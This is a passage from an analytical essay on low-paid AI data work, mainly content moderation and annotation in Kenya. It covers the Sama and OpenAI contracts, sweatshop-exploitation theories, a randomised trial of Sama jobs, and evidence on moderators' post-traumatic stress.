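Content moderation is the clearest case. Software already does a lot of it by searching for banned words, comparing images with known illegal ones, and using models trained to recognise abuse. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, argue that such systems do badly when people mix languages, invent code words to avoid detection or use new forms of speech such as Sheng, a variety of Swahili. They cite a leaked Facebook document according to which the company's algorithms wrongly treated non-violent Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. Models have improved greatly since that leak, so the figure is out of date. The underlying problem will last longer because people keep changing how they speak, sometimes to get past the filter.

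There is recent evidence that low-paid people still do this work. Most of the Kenyans in Wilson and colleagues' December 2025 survey reported labelling data and half reported moderating content, although some may have been describing earlier jobs. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, writes that nearly everyone he spoke to in Kenya had done data labelling or moderation or knew someone who had, and that the workers often earn a few dollars a day. He spoke to them on a short visit, and some were labour organisers, so his account cannot show how common the work is. Sama's Nairobi office still had enough work from Meta in early 2026 that it announced 1,108 redundancies when the contract ended (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). The firm went into liquidation in November and blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor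 Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). Neither event is good evidence that machines took over the work.

AI also still depends on people for languages with little written material online. A model trained on little Swahili will write poor Swahili examples and mislabel those that people write, so it cannot easily make up the shortage. Wilson and colleagues found that English made up 57% of the volume of public datasets on the website Hugging Face, although only 18% of the world's people speak it. Only 306 languages had any dataset of their own, and 97 of those had exactly one.

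Findings on how well models label data are mixed. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models matched or beat crowd workers at labelling emotions and opinions, and others in which a slightly different instruction changed the labels. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) reports that people were still better at sarcasm and ambiguity. Much of this evidence comes from models that are now obsolete, so it is more useful for showing where models tend to go wrong than how often they do so today.

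A shortage of data in a language creates jobs only if someone pays to fix it. The Tanzanian farming chatbot needed money from a charitable foundation, and Du and Okolo note that Facebook hired only a few moderators for Afghanistan, where it removed less than 1% of hate speech. Work in small languages could therefore remain necessary but employ very few people.

Low-paid data work may be most likely to grow in recordings for training robots. The web has plenty of text but far less first-person video of hands folding a shirt or tightening a bolt. Ego4D, which Wilson and colleagues describe, has 3,670 hours of such video from 923 people in 74 locations, or about four hours each. Appen sells recordings of robots' movements. People need no degree to film housework, and companies can buy the footage wherever wages are low. But neither source covers who makes the recordings that companies now buy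 or how much those people earn, so it is only a plausible guess that poor people will do most of this work.

The evidence on safety ratings, in which people judge whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous or offensive, is also thin. Appen sells this kind of testing, and Koebler describes Kenyan workers who moderate the outputs of AI tools. Some of Wilson and colleagues' respondents had checked users' preferences, but the survey did not separate safety from style. Laboratories can give routine cases to a model and disputed ones to people. The people needed depend on the case, from a chemist for a question about making a toxin to someone from Nairobi for an insult in Sheng.

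### Three claims about dependence

The claim that AI was built with low-paid work is the strongest of the three, and it would remain true even if automation replaced that work. The models that now label data were developed from earlier systems that learned from people's labels and rankings. It is harder to show that companies needed the work to be cheap, since they might have paid more, built smaller datasets or taken longer.

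AI still needs human work in general, since laboratories would hardly spend so much on experts if they could do without them. As late as 30 November 2026, the science writer John Horgan published an email in which Mercor invited generalists to write prompts and grade models' reasoning (*Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, Horgan 2026). The evidence shows that companies still use low-paid work, but not that they need it. They need moderators who understand Sheng, but could pay them more than $1.27 an hour. Paying 10,000 workers the Kenyan average of $216 a month costs about $26 million a year. Tripling their wages would cost another $52 million, around 5% of what one leading laboratory reportedly spends on human data in a year.

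Predictions about later needs are much less certain. So far, people have moved to harder tasks as models took over the easier ones, which suggests that some human work will remain. But the new tasks increasingly go to people with professional experience, and a set of grading criteria can be useful long after its author has left. Robots may also need fewer recordings of people once they can learn from their own practice. Critics take an unnecessary risk if they rest their argument on permanent dependence, because mistreatment of workers in 2022 was wrong whether or not AI developers still need such workers in 2030.

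### From low pay to lost jobs

If companies need less low-paid work, the part of the critique about annotators' bargaining power applies mostly to the past. The part about data subjects is unaffected, since a farmer's photographs can train a model whether a person or a machine labels them. The third premise, that the value ends up elsewhere, may become more plausible, because workers helped to train models that now do their jobs, and the savings go to the companies. The complaint is then that companies withdraw jobs without giving workers compensation or a share in the result. Du and Okolo report that civil society groups fear "Global Northification", in which moderation software from rich countries threatens livelihoods elsewhere. They want companies to redesign the jobs around workers' knowledge of local languages and culture instead of eliminating them.

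Compensation is the easier demand to defend, because many countries already require employers to give notice and severance pay when they make people redundant. But these rules do little for self-employed platform workers or for staff whose short contracts run out.

A share in the result is harder to justify. A bricklayer who has received her wages has no claim on the building's future rent, and a company could argue that paid labellers have no claim on a model's future revenue. The comparison is weaker if the wage was unfair or the workers did not know they were training their replacement. Even then, the value of one person's labels after several generations of models would be almost impossible to calculate and would probably be close to nothing, as it was for one person's data. A common fund for retraining or income support would avoid that calculation, but someone would still have to decide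 which companies pay into it and which workers qualify.

Automation also weakens workers' bargaining position, because a client who can switch to a model has less to fear from a strike. Companies can argue that higher wages would only speed up job losses. The argument is weak for simple labelling, where a model already costs less than a worker paid $1.27 an hour. Where clients still hire people, they presumably want something that models do not yet provide, and a moderate pay rise should not change that. Workers who lose their jobs anyway may be worse off, even if they were underpaid, because their next work may pay less.

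## Whether low pay is exploitation if workers gain from the job

People who would be worse off without a job can still have a fair complaint about what it pays. Critics of AI companies often call low pay for data work exploitation, or taking unfair advantage of someone. Defenders reply that a company can hardly be exploiting people when it offers them the best job they can get. Philosophers and economists had this argument earlier about sweatshops, factories in poor countries that make clothes or shoes for foreign brands in harsh conditions for low wages.

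### The defence of the buyer

*Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (Zwolinski 2007) gives a careful defence of companies that buy from sweatshops. Its argument, applied to an annotator in Nairobi, has five premises.

1. The annotator chooses the job, even if she has few other options.
2. The job leaves her better off than her alternatives would.
3. The deal harms nobody else.
4. The buyer had no duty to offer her any work.
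5. If a deal benefits someone, she consents to it and it harms nobody else, then making the deal cannot be morally worse than having nothing to do with her.

Therefore, a company that buys cheap annotation from Nairobi acts no worse than one that buys none. Most people do not blame a company for buying none, so they should not blame the buyer either.

Premise 5 is what the philosopher Alan Wertheimer called the non-worseness principle. Zwolinski supports it with an example from Indonesia. In 1996, workers at a Nike plant in Serang earned the legal minimum of 5,200 rupiah a day, while a typical farm worker earned 2,000. Critics attacked Nike over the factory workers' pay, but hardly anyone blamed it for doing nothing for the farm workers, who were much poorer. Zwolinski finds it odd to blame a company for helping some people a little when we don't blame others for helping nobody.

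Zwolinski's main conclusion is that outsiders, such as governments and campaigners, should not take the job away through bans, boycotts or rules that make it too expensive to offer. Zwolinski compares this to a mugging. A victim held at gunpoint would rather hand over his wallet than die, and a bystander who stops him from handing it over does not help him. Poverty may likewise force people into bad jobs, but removing the best of their bad options leaves them worse off. Zwolinski does not say that a worker's choice makes her employer's behaviour right, so someone could accept this conclusion and still think the pay unfair.

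Zwolinski also accepts limits to this defence. Workers may not know what a job involves when they take it. Zwolinski would give them the information rather than close the workplace, which for data work would mean telling recruits in advance if they will be reading descriptions of child abuse. Zwolinski also accepts that an employer who violates workers' rights exploits them even if they gain from the job overall, and gives the example of a pregnant factory worker who miscarried after a threat of dismissal kept her from seeking medical help. By this standard, a client that rejects usable labels to avoid paying, but keeps them anyway, would probably be exploiting the annotator too.

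An essay in the magazine Noema explains that three beliefs about sweatshops cannot all be true: that a company may permissibly hire nobody, that hiring people on poor terms can wrong them even when they gain, and that the non-worseness principle is correct. Zwolinski gives up the second belief. Someone could instead keep the principle and say that rich companies also do wrong when they do nothing for the poor. This position is consistent, but it condemns nearly every company and most well-off people. Critics of data work usually have to reject the principle.

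There are good reasons to think that low pay can be exploitative even if workers gain from the job. A homeowner has no duty to let her spare room, but if she lets it to someone who would otherwise sleep outside, she has to repair the heating when it breaks, even though the tenant is better off in a cold room than on the street. Someone who disagrees could reply that more rooms would stay empty if landlords had to meet high standards. That may be a reason to keep the law lenient, but it doesn't make the cold room fair to the tenant.

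### A randomised trial of Sama's jobs

Premise 2 is a factual claim, and researchers have tested it on annotation work. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft ran a randomised trial with Sama, the outsourcing firm that many of the Kenyan workers in the union's survey had worked for, and reported it in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (2021). The trial lasted from 2016 to 2020, according to *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, the research organisation that carried out the trial.

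The participants were 1,115 people who had applied for a free training course at Sama. They were 24 years old on average, half were women, and about 60% were unemployed. The course lasted ten days, five hours a day, and covered basic digital skills and how to look for work. The researchers divided the applicants at random into three groups:

- 281 people received neither training nor a referral (the control group).
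- 286 people received the training but could not apply for a job at Sama.
- 548 people received the training and a referral to Sama, where they still had to pass an interview.

The last group is larger because Sama won a big contract during the study and needed staff, so for three months nobody was assigned to training alone. The people Sama hired did tasks such as tagging and annotating images for clients including Google and Walmart. Pay and benefits averaged $301 a month for about 22 nine-hour shifts, or $1.52 an hour.

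The researchers interviewed people by phone about 16 months and again about two and a half years after they joined. The table shows the later results, which are more reliable because many people in the referral group were hard to reach at work during the first round.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of training alone | Effect of training and referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings (shillings) | 13,440 | +2,033 (not significant) | +4,973 (37%) |
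| Unemployed | 30% | −1 point (not significant) | −10 points |
| Hours worked per week | 27.3 | +0.7 (not significant) | +6.0 (22%) |
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 4.7 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.5 |

The referral clearly helped people, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Based on the standard error, the true gain in earnings was probably between 15% and 59%. Covid-19 also made the gain look larger, because about a fifth of the final interviews took place after restrictions began in March 2020, when the control group's incomes fell and Sama's staff could work from home. Among people interviewed before the restrictions, the gain was 27%.

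These figures compare everyone in the referral group with the control group, but only half of the referral group ever worked at Sama. If the referral helped only those people, they each gained roughly 10,000 shillings a month, about three quarters of the control group's average earnings. Women gained more than men (60% against 26%), partly because women in the control group earned little.

Much of the gain came from working more hours. Earnings rose by 37% and hours by 22%, so average hourly earnings were only about 12% higher than in the control group. This calculation is crude because it uses group averages, but it suggests that Sama's main advantage over other jobs in Nairobi was steady full-time work.

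Training alone did much less. After 16 months, people who had only taken the course were earning slightly less than the control group by one measure. Atkin and colleagues think the course made them hope for technical jobs they could not find. The men had recovered by the final interviews, but the women apparently had not.

The trial is good evidence for premise 2, at least for applicants to this firm. Sama was a partner in the study, which calls for some caution, but random assignment makes it hard for a partner to engineer such a result. The larger problem is that the result may not apply to other data work. The participants worked in an office with health care, a pension and subsidised meals, which microtask platforms do not offer. They mostly labelled ordinary images, so the trial cannot show whether people gain from a job that exposes them to violent material and may injure them.

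### Sama's own claims about poverty

Sama, formerly Samasource, was the best-known example of impact sourcing, the deliberate hiring of poor people. Leila Janah founded it as a non-profit in 2008, and it became a for-profit company in 2019. It recruited through organisations based in Nairobi's low-income settlements, and its training programme allowed it to hire people who would otherwise have failed its selection process. Applicants needed a high school certificate and good English, so the programme reached jobless young people but not the least educated.

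Samasource claimed much larger gains than the trial found. It said that its workers' incomes had quadrupled after four years, according to *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026). The trial suggests how an honest calculation could produce such a figure and still mislead. Average earnings in the referral group rose about fivefold between the first and last interviews, but earnings in the control group rose 3.6-fold, even though hardly any of its members worked at Sama. People tend to apply for free training when they are young and out of work, and many of them later find work anyway. If Samasource only compared incomes before and after, it took credit for a lot of this ordinary recovery.

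The Ukrainian news site Mezha reports that Sama also claimed to have helped more than 50,000 people escape poverty. The Nairobi training programme had 4,134 graduates by the end of 2020, so the larger figure presumably includes other programmes, workers' families or both. Judging the claim also requires a definition of poverty and an estimate of how many people would have escaped it without Sama.

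Samasource wanted its workers to move on to other jobs within two years, according to Vota. Entry-level staff stayed for 25 months on average in 2020, close to that target. The trial also found substantial income gains among people who had already left Sama, so the experience may have helped them elsewhere. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya's AI Hub* (2026) reports that Meta, whose exit led to the 1,108 redundancies, was Sama's biggest client. The people who lost their jobs were all looking for work in the same city at the same time, so they may have had a harder time than people who left for a better job. A firm that hires people because they are poor should worry more than most about relying on one client, since its staff have the least savings to fall back on.

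### What OpenAI paid and what workers received

The best-documented price for outsourced annotation comes from a contract that OpenAI signed with Sama in late 2021. OpenAI needed labelled examples of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence to build a filter that recognised toxic text. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) drew on internal documents and interviews with four Sama employees who had worked on the project.

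OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Most of the workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and more senior staff who checked the labels could earn up to $2. The pay included a monthly bonus of about $70 for the explicit material. TIME reported that the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, while Atkin and colleagues put Sama's usual pay at about two and a half times the minimum wage. Both comparisons can be right because Kenya sets different minimums for different jobs and places.

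PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave* reports that about 36 people worked on the project and each had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. At that speed, OpenAI paid 45 to 75 cents per passage, of which the lowest-paid workers received 5 to 8 cents.

Sama disputed parts of this account. It said workers had to label 70 passages a shift and could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but it would not say which jobs paid the higher rates. It also said the $12.50 covered all its costs, including infrastructure, benefits, and pay for quality analysts and team leaders. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

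Sama's point about costs matters, because the difference between $12.50 and $2 was not all profit. Nobody outside the firm knows how much of it was. But the contract does show how much a pay rise would have cost OpenAI if every other cost had stayed the same:

rise in the client's price = increase in hourly pay ÷ $12.50

| Change in hourly take-home pay | New price per hour | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|
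| $1.32 to $2.64 | $13.82 | 11% |
| $2 to $4 | $14.50 | 16% |
| $1.32 to $4 | $15.18 | 21% |

Doubling the best-paid workers' wages would therefore have raised the price by 16%. This is a slight underestimate, because take-home pay leaves out tax. If tax and other payroll charges added a third to the cost of the rise, going from $2 to $4 an hour would cost $2.67 an hour and raise the price by 21%. Analysts and team leaders whose pay is part of the $12.50 might also want a rise, but the rent and the computers would cost the same as before.

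The contracts were small, worth about $200,000 in total. At $12.50 an hour, that would buy about 16,000 hours of work, so paying workers an extra $2 an hour would have cost about $32,000. Sama ended the work early, so OpenAI did not pay the full amount. By January 2023, OpenAI was reportedly in talks with investors who valued it at $29 billion. It could easily have afforded higher pay, but this alone doesn't prove that it owed the workers more, since customers don't normally owe a higher price because they are rich.

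### Theories of an unfair deal

Wertheimer's theory of exploitation is about unfair prices. Zwolinski describes the court case Wertheimer uses to explain it. A ship in distress asked a nearby tugboat for help, and the tug's master offered a rope for £1,000. The ship's master agreed but later sued, and the court gave him back £800. The rescue was worth far more than £1,000 to him, so he gained from the deal. On Wertheimer's view, he was still exploited because he had a right to a rescue at a reasonable price.

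Wertheimer's benchmark for a reasonable price is roughly what people would pay in a competitive market, where neither side can take advantage of the other's emergency. By this benchmark, low pay for data work is not necessarily exploitation. The tug was the only one in reach, whereas Nairobi has many employers, and wages there are low mainly because so many people are looking for work. A competitive market with high unemployment can produce a wage of $1.50 an hour. To show that such a wage is exploitative, critics would have to show that something had distorted the market, such as secrecy about the work or a platform so large that workers have nowhere else to go.

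Other writers look at how the two sides share the gain. Suppose an annotator earns $2 an hour and could earn $1.20 elsewhere, the other costs are $10.50, and the client pays $12.50 but would pay up to $20 rather than go without the labels. The figures for the other job and the client's limit are invented. The worker gains 80 cents an hour and the client gains $7.50, for a total of $8.30, while the outsourcing firm makes no profit. An equal split would give the worker $5.35 an hour. But an equal split isn't obviously the fair one, and outsiders rarely know the most a client would pay.

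Zwolinski doubts that anyone can produce a theory of fair wages, but suggests that wages may be unfair if firms using sweatshops make much higher profits than similar firms that don't. This test works badly for AI companies. OpenAI was losing money when it hired Sama, and its investors were paying for the chance of large profits later, so by this test it could not have exploited anyone in 2021, however little it paid.

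Ruth Sample's theory of exploitation is based on respect instead of price. According to Zwolinski, she thinks that exploiting people means degrading them and failing to respect their value as human beings. This explains why exploitation can seem worse than neglect even when neglect does more damage. Zwolinski replies that people who freely consent to a wage are not obviously being degraded, and that ignoring someone completely is no more respectful than paying her too little. The first reply seems weak for people who accept a job because they cannot feed their families otherwise. In annotation, Sample's theory would make clients' treatment of workers matter as well as pay. A client that threatens to ban workers without pay for poor answers, and gives them no way to report mistakes in its instructions, treats them with little respect at any wage.

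In *Needs Exploitation* (2008), Jeremy Snyder bases the duty on need. Everyone has a general duty to help people in need but may usually choose whom to help and how much. Snyder argues that employers have less choice about their own employees, who depend on them. An employer should share as much of its gain as it reasonably can until its employees reach a decent minimum standard of living. Under this theory, a full-time annotator who supports her children on $250 a month has a strong claim, while a French student who labels images for pocket money has almost none, even at the same hourly rate. The theory is harder to apply to the Egyptian platform workers, who spent about 12 hours a week on several sites, because no single company could be responsible for their whole standard of living. It is also unclear whether the duty falls on OpenAI or on Sama, the formal employer.

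Structural theories put most of the blame on the conditions in which people make such deals. A graduate in Nairobi accepts $1.50 an hour because jobs are scarce, rich countries will not give her a work visa, and labour law protects her poorly. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, even those who break no rules. Barnes (2013), in *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, similarly considers the non-worseness principle a misleading defence of sweatshops because it leaves out the duty to change the conditions that make such deals attractive.

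Zwolinski accepts part of this. The defence assumes that a company only adds to workers' options, but a company can also remove options, for instance by putting local firms out of business or helping to suppress unions. In El Salvador, a labour ministry report from 2000 found no union with a collective contract in 229 export factories with about 85,000 workers, because employers dismissed and blacklisted people who tried to organise. Zwolinski writes that the argument as stated does not succeed if companies make unions harder to form across a whole economy. The defence would therefore cover an AI company that only buys annotation in a country, but not one that also lobbies against labour protections there.

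Snyder's theory seems the most useful of these for annotation. It explains why the same wage can be acceptable for one person and wrong for another, and it limits what an employer owes to what it can reasonably afford. It implies that workers on the OpenAI contract should have been paid more, since they depended on the job and a pay rise would have cost the client little. The case for Sama's responsibility is weaker, because a firm that competes on price may have had little to share.

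### Would higher pay move the jobs elsewhere?

The usual objection to higher pay is that clients will take the work to a cheaper country. Zwolinski warns that minimum wages, safety rules and better enforcement of existing law can all have this effect because they raise the cost of employing people. A government that stops exploitation by driving employers away leaves its citizens worse off.

The risk to workers' jobs depends on who raises the pay. An outsourcing firm that raises its price by 16% on its own may lose the whole contract to a competitor that does not. A country that raises its minimum wage alone faces a similar risk, although English speakers with experience of the work are easier to find in some countries than in others. A client that decides to pay more does not create this risk, because the jobs would be lost only if the client itself left. OpenAI could have written a minimum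 wage into its contract and paid the difference. Zwolinski objects to industry-wide standards, which are compulsory for each firm and may drive out those that cannot afford them, but not to companies that choose to pay more.

Nobody seems to have measured how clients respond when data workers' pay goes up. Sama's loss of the Meta contract does not settle the question. Capital FM reports that Sama tried and failed to keep the work, and Meta said it was leaving because Sama did not meet its standards. If Sama was right to blame lawsuits for its liquidation, legal disputes over working conditions can lead to job losses even when wages do not rise. Those losses are a real drawback of bringing such cases, but they seem a poor reason for workers to put up with unlawful treatment.

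A pay rise can benefit annotators as a group even if many of them lose their jobs. As a rough example, suppose 100 annotators earn $2 an hour and could earn $1.20 elsewhere, so together they gain $80 an hour from the job. If pay doubles to $4, each annotator who keeps the job gains $2.80 an hour, and the client could cut 71 jobs while leaving the group's total gain slightly higher than before. If the annotators who lost their jobs found no other work, the group would break even at 50 job losses.

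Unless a client left altogether, it would have to react very strongly to a 16% price rise to cut half its workforce. But even if workers earn more in total, some may lose their jobs because others' pay rises, and they may be the ones with the fewest alternatives. Critics who want higher pay should also want notice periods, severance pay or a gradual increase, and they should put pressure on clients before they put it on outsourcing firms.

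### What workers object to

Data workers mostly ask for better terms, not for an end to the work. Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, reports that more than 100 former workers in Kenya are seeking accountability for working conditions they call exploitative. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* quotes a worker named Paul, who told The Washington Post that he knew the budget for AI was big but that "None of that is trickling down to us". Paul is complaining about his share of the gain, and he could do so even if the job was the best he could find. Kenyan workers also voted to form a union, which would make little sense if they wanted the jobs to disappear.

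These complaints are compatible with premise 2. Taking a job shows that someone prefers it to her other options, but not that she thinks the pay is fair. Defenders who ask outsiders to respect workers' choices should also respect their choice to organise. A union also has an advantage over outside campaigners, because its members are the people who would lose work if a client left. They can decide for themselves how much of that risk to take for higher pay, provided that the firm lets them bargain and does not dismiss them for trying.

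## Psychological harm from content moderation

Higher pay would not address all of the workers' complaints, because many content moderators say the job made them ill. Most research on their health covers people who worked for social media companies, but Chukunzira, in *Digital chains, mental strains*, interviewed both moderators and AI data labellers in Nairobi and describes psychological strain in both groups.

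### What a moderator sees in a shift

*In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a 27-year-old Ethiopian, here called Wabe, who reviewed Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi. He had 60 to 70 seconds to judge each photo or video. At that speed, he would review 410 to 480 items in an eight-hour shift without breaks. In January 2022 he opened a video of a massacre in Ethiopia's civil war and recognised some of the victims as people he had grown up with. He asked for a five-minute break, and his supervisor refused.

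Moderators often take 10 to 30 seconds to make a decision, and some make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025). Much of the material is harmless, such as spam. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that African moderators work eight to ten hours a day and cannot skip an item, however graphic it is.

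How much disturbing material moderators see varies a lot between employers. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. These moderators spent an average of three hours a day on distressing content, and about two thirds had reviewed child abuse. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, 44% of moderators saw content they found distressing less than once a month, or never.

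Employers usually offer some counselling. Meta told CNN that its contracts with outsourcing firms cover counselling, training and fair pay, and that moderators can choose to see graphic content blurred or in black and white (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). But workers may have little time to use the counselling. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* reports that some supervisors threatened people who took more than 90 minutes of wellbeing breaks a week.

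### How watching can cause trauma

People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) relive a terrible event in nightmares or flashbacks, avoid reminders of it, feel constantly on guard, and often come to think badly of themselves or the world. Doctors diagnose it when the symptoms last more than a month and disrupt ordinary life. The American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, counts events that someone has seen only on a screen only if they had to watch them for work, so a content moderator can be diagnosed with PTSD.

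Secondary trauma is a broader term for the distress people develop from repeated contact with other people's suffering. Researchers studied it in police officers and social workers long before they studied it in moderators. In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), doctors in Barcelona used the idea to describe a moderator with PTSD.

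Gauthier and colleagues explain the harm as a form of fear learning. During an attack, a person's brain links the danger to whatever sights and sounds are present, and these can later trigger fear on their own. People also learn fear by watching others get hurt. This can be useful, as when someone sees a bad crash on television and avoids that junction, but a moderator may see hundreds of such scenes and develop fears that don't protect her from anything. Stockwell mentions a former moderator who became afraid of dotted patterns after seeing a picture of maggots in a decomposing hand.

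This makes harm plausible but doesn't show how common it is. Watching an attack is generally less damaging than being attacked. Gauthier and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 4% of people who experience a potentially traumatic event develop PTSD.

### The diagnoses filed in court in Kenya

The best-known evidence comes from Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. Lawyers filed his reports in December 2024 in a case against Meta and Sama. Of the 185 former Facebook moderators who were suing, 144 volunteered for an assessment, and Kanyanya classed 81% of them as having severe PTSD.

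Press reports often give a larger number. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, for example, says that Kanyanya diagnosed more than 140 people with severe PTSD, anxiety disorder and depression. That number seems to include everyone with at least one of these conditions. Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the case, said the work had traumatised 100% of "hundreds" of moderators tested, but "hundreds" doesn't fit a group of 144.

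In an affidavit quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Kanyanya wrote that many moderators were still in "a precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped the work.

People who sue over an illness are more likely to be ill than their colleagues, so the 81% rate among the claimants can't be used to estimate how many moderators have PTSD. But even if none of their colleagues had PTSD, the 117 cases would equal 45% of the 260 moderators at the Nairobi office when they lost their jobs in 2023. The true share is lower, because the claimants had worked there at various times from 2019 and some of their colleagues must have left earlier. If 600 people had worked there in total, it would be about 20%. Surveys of the general population in different countries find that between 0.2% and 8.4% of people have had PTSD in the past year. The Nairobi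 rate would be as low as 8.4% only if the office had employed about 1,400 moderators over those four years.

Selection alone therefore probably can't explain the result. The diagnoses could also be wrong, because PTSD is diagnosed largely from what patients say and these patients had money at stake. A psychiatrist will catch some exaggeration but not all of it. But even if half of the 117 diagnoses were mistaken, one office would still have produced nearly 60 severe cases.

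### Surveys outside the lawsuit

Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries, most of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok. They used the CORE-10, a questionnaire with ten questions about the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. A total of 20 or more means moderate-to-severe or severe distress, and 74 people (55%) scored that high.

In the study, the share was 78% for Meta and 47% for TikTok. The TikTok figure apparently covers only former moderators, because the share among current ones was 32%. All of the Meta respondents were also former moderators, so the comparison is fairer than it looks. The team did not recruit Meta's current moderators because their employer might have been watching them closely. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that Meta had moved its African moderation to Ghana after the Kenyan lawsuits,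 and that conditions there are even worse. So there is still very little clinical evidence about the people who took over the work.

The sample came from moderators' online groups, and former moderators on the research team helped design the study. People with bad experiences may have been more eager to reply.

Spence and DeMarco's survey has much less of this problem, because 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international entertainment company took part. They report moderate-to-severe distress in 24% of participants. This figure is not directly comparable with the 55%, because their category seems to start at 15 points instead of 20. With a 15-point threshold, the figure for current TikTok moderators in Africa would be 64%.

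Abdelkadir and colleagues treat the entertainment company as a global benchmark and conclude that African moderators are worse off than moderators elsewhere. One company cannot represent moderators worldwide, and its staff saw distressing content less often. Only 29% of them saw it every day, while 66% of the African respondents saw it several times a day. The African moderators were clearly in a worse state, but their greater exposure to distressing content may explain more of the difference than their location does.

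### Clinical interviews and a comparison group

Questionnaires can suggest that someone has PTSD, but a diagnosis requires an interview. Gauthier and colleagues used both methods in an American study of 19 moderators and 26 people who labelled data or did technical support. The second group had similar incomes and education to the moderators but did not expect to see disturbing content.

| Result | Moderators (19) | Labelling and support staff (26) |
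|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 5 (26%) | 4 (15%) |
| PTSD, by interview | 1 (5%) | 0 |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 8 (42%) | 8 (31%) |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 3 (16%) | 0 |
| Major depression in the past, by interview | 11 (58%) | 7 (27%) |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 2 (11%) | 10 (38%) |

The questionnaire found five probable cases of PTSD among the moderators, and the interviewers found one. In the larger international sample, 26% of moderators also scored above the PTSD threshold, but nobody interviewed them. If the questionnaire overcounted as badly in that sample, the true figure would be about 5%. Nineteen people are too few to support such a correction, but the gap between the questionnaire and the interviews is a good reason not to quote the 26% as a rate of PTSD.

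Gauthier and colleagues also report that interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than the other group's. This result is nearly meaningless because interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had experienced a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators qualified through their work, but only one of the 26 people in the other group qualified, and the other 25 seem to have been scored as zero.

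The difference in current mood disorders is more suggestive but still weak evidence. All three cases were among the moderators, which would happen by chance about 7% of the time if the disorders were unrelated to the job. Past depression was twice as common among moderators, but some of it may have begun before they took the job, and nobody had assessed them beforehand.

### How much of the illness comes from the content

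Moderators who see more distressing material tend to be worse off, which is the best evidence that the content itself does damage. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who saw such material daily scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Abdelkadir and colleagues found a rise of 0.9 points for each step on a seven-step scale of exposure, or 5.4 points from the bottom to the top. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link with daily hours of exposure, but most of their moderators spent similar amounts of time on such material, so a link would have been hard to detect.

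One problem with this evidence is that Spence and DeMarco asked how often moderators saw content that the moderators themselves found distressing. Someone who is already depressed may find more of it distressing, so depression could partly explain the reported exposure.

Many African moderators had also lived through violence before they took the job. Wabe had been tortured and imprisoned in Ethiopia. Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *The Silent Toll of AI Safety* argues that footage of regional wars can reopen trauma in people from those regions. This makes it harder to say how much of someone's PTSD is due to the job. But earlier trauma is a poor defence for an employer, because aggravating an existing injury is still harm, and a firm that hires refugees from a war to watch videos of that war can expect some of them to suffer.

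Other parts of the job are stressful too. Many of the moderators Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed had moved to another country for the work, and some had expired permits because their employer failed to renew them. One said his heart failed whenever he saw a police officer. Moderators had also signed non-disclosure agreements, and some felt too ashamed of what they watched to talk about it at home. The employer is responsible for much of the distress from these causes, though this distress is not evidence that watching videos is traumatic.

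Former TikTok moderators scored about four points higher than current ones. The researchers see this as a sign of lasting harm, which fits what Kanyanya wrote about his patients. But people who become ill are also more likely to leave, and losing a job is distressing in itself. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who had not. Illness can also keep people out of work, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of unemployment.

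If moderators who become ill leave, surveys of current staff will understate the job's risks. The lawsuit is biased in the opposite direction. The evidence makes it very likely that heavy exposure to graphic material makes some moderators seriously ill. It doesn't show what share of them become ill, and estimates from 5% to 45% can be defended for different workplaces.

### A study that could settle the question

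*Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) notes that few studies have followed moderators over time, so researchers borrow evidence from emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers. A much better study would interview recruits before their first shift and again after six months, a year and two years, including everyone who had left the job. The interviewers would not know what work each person had done.

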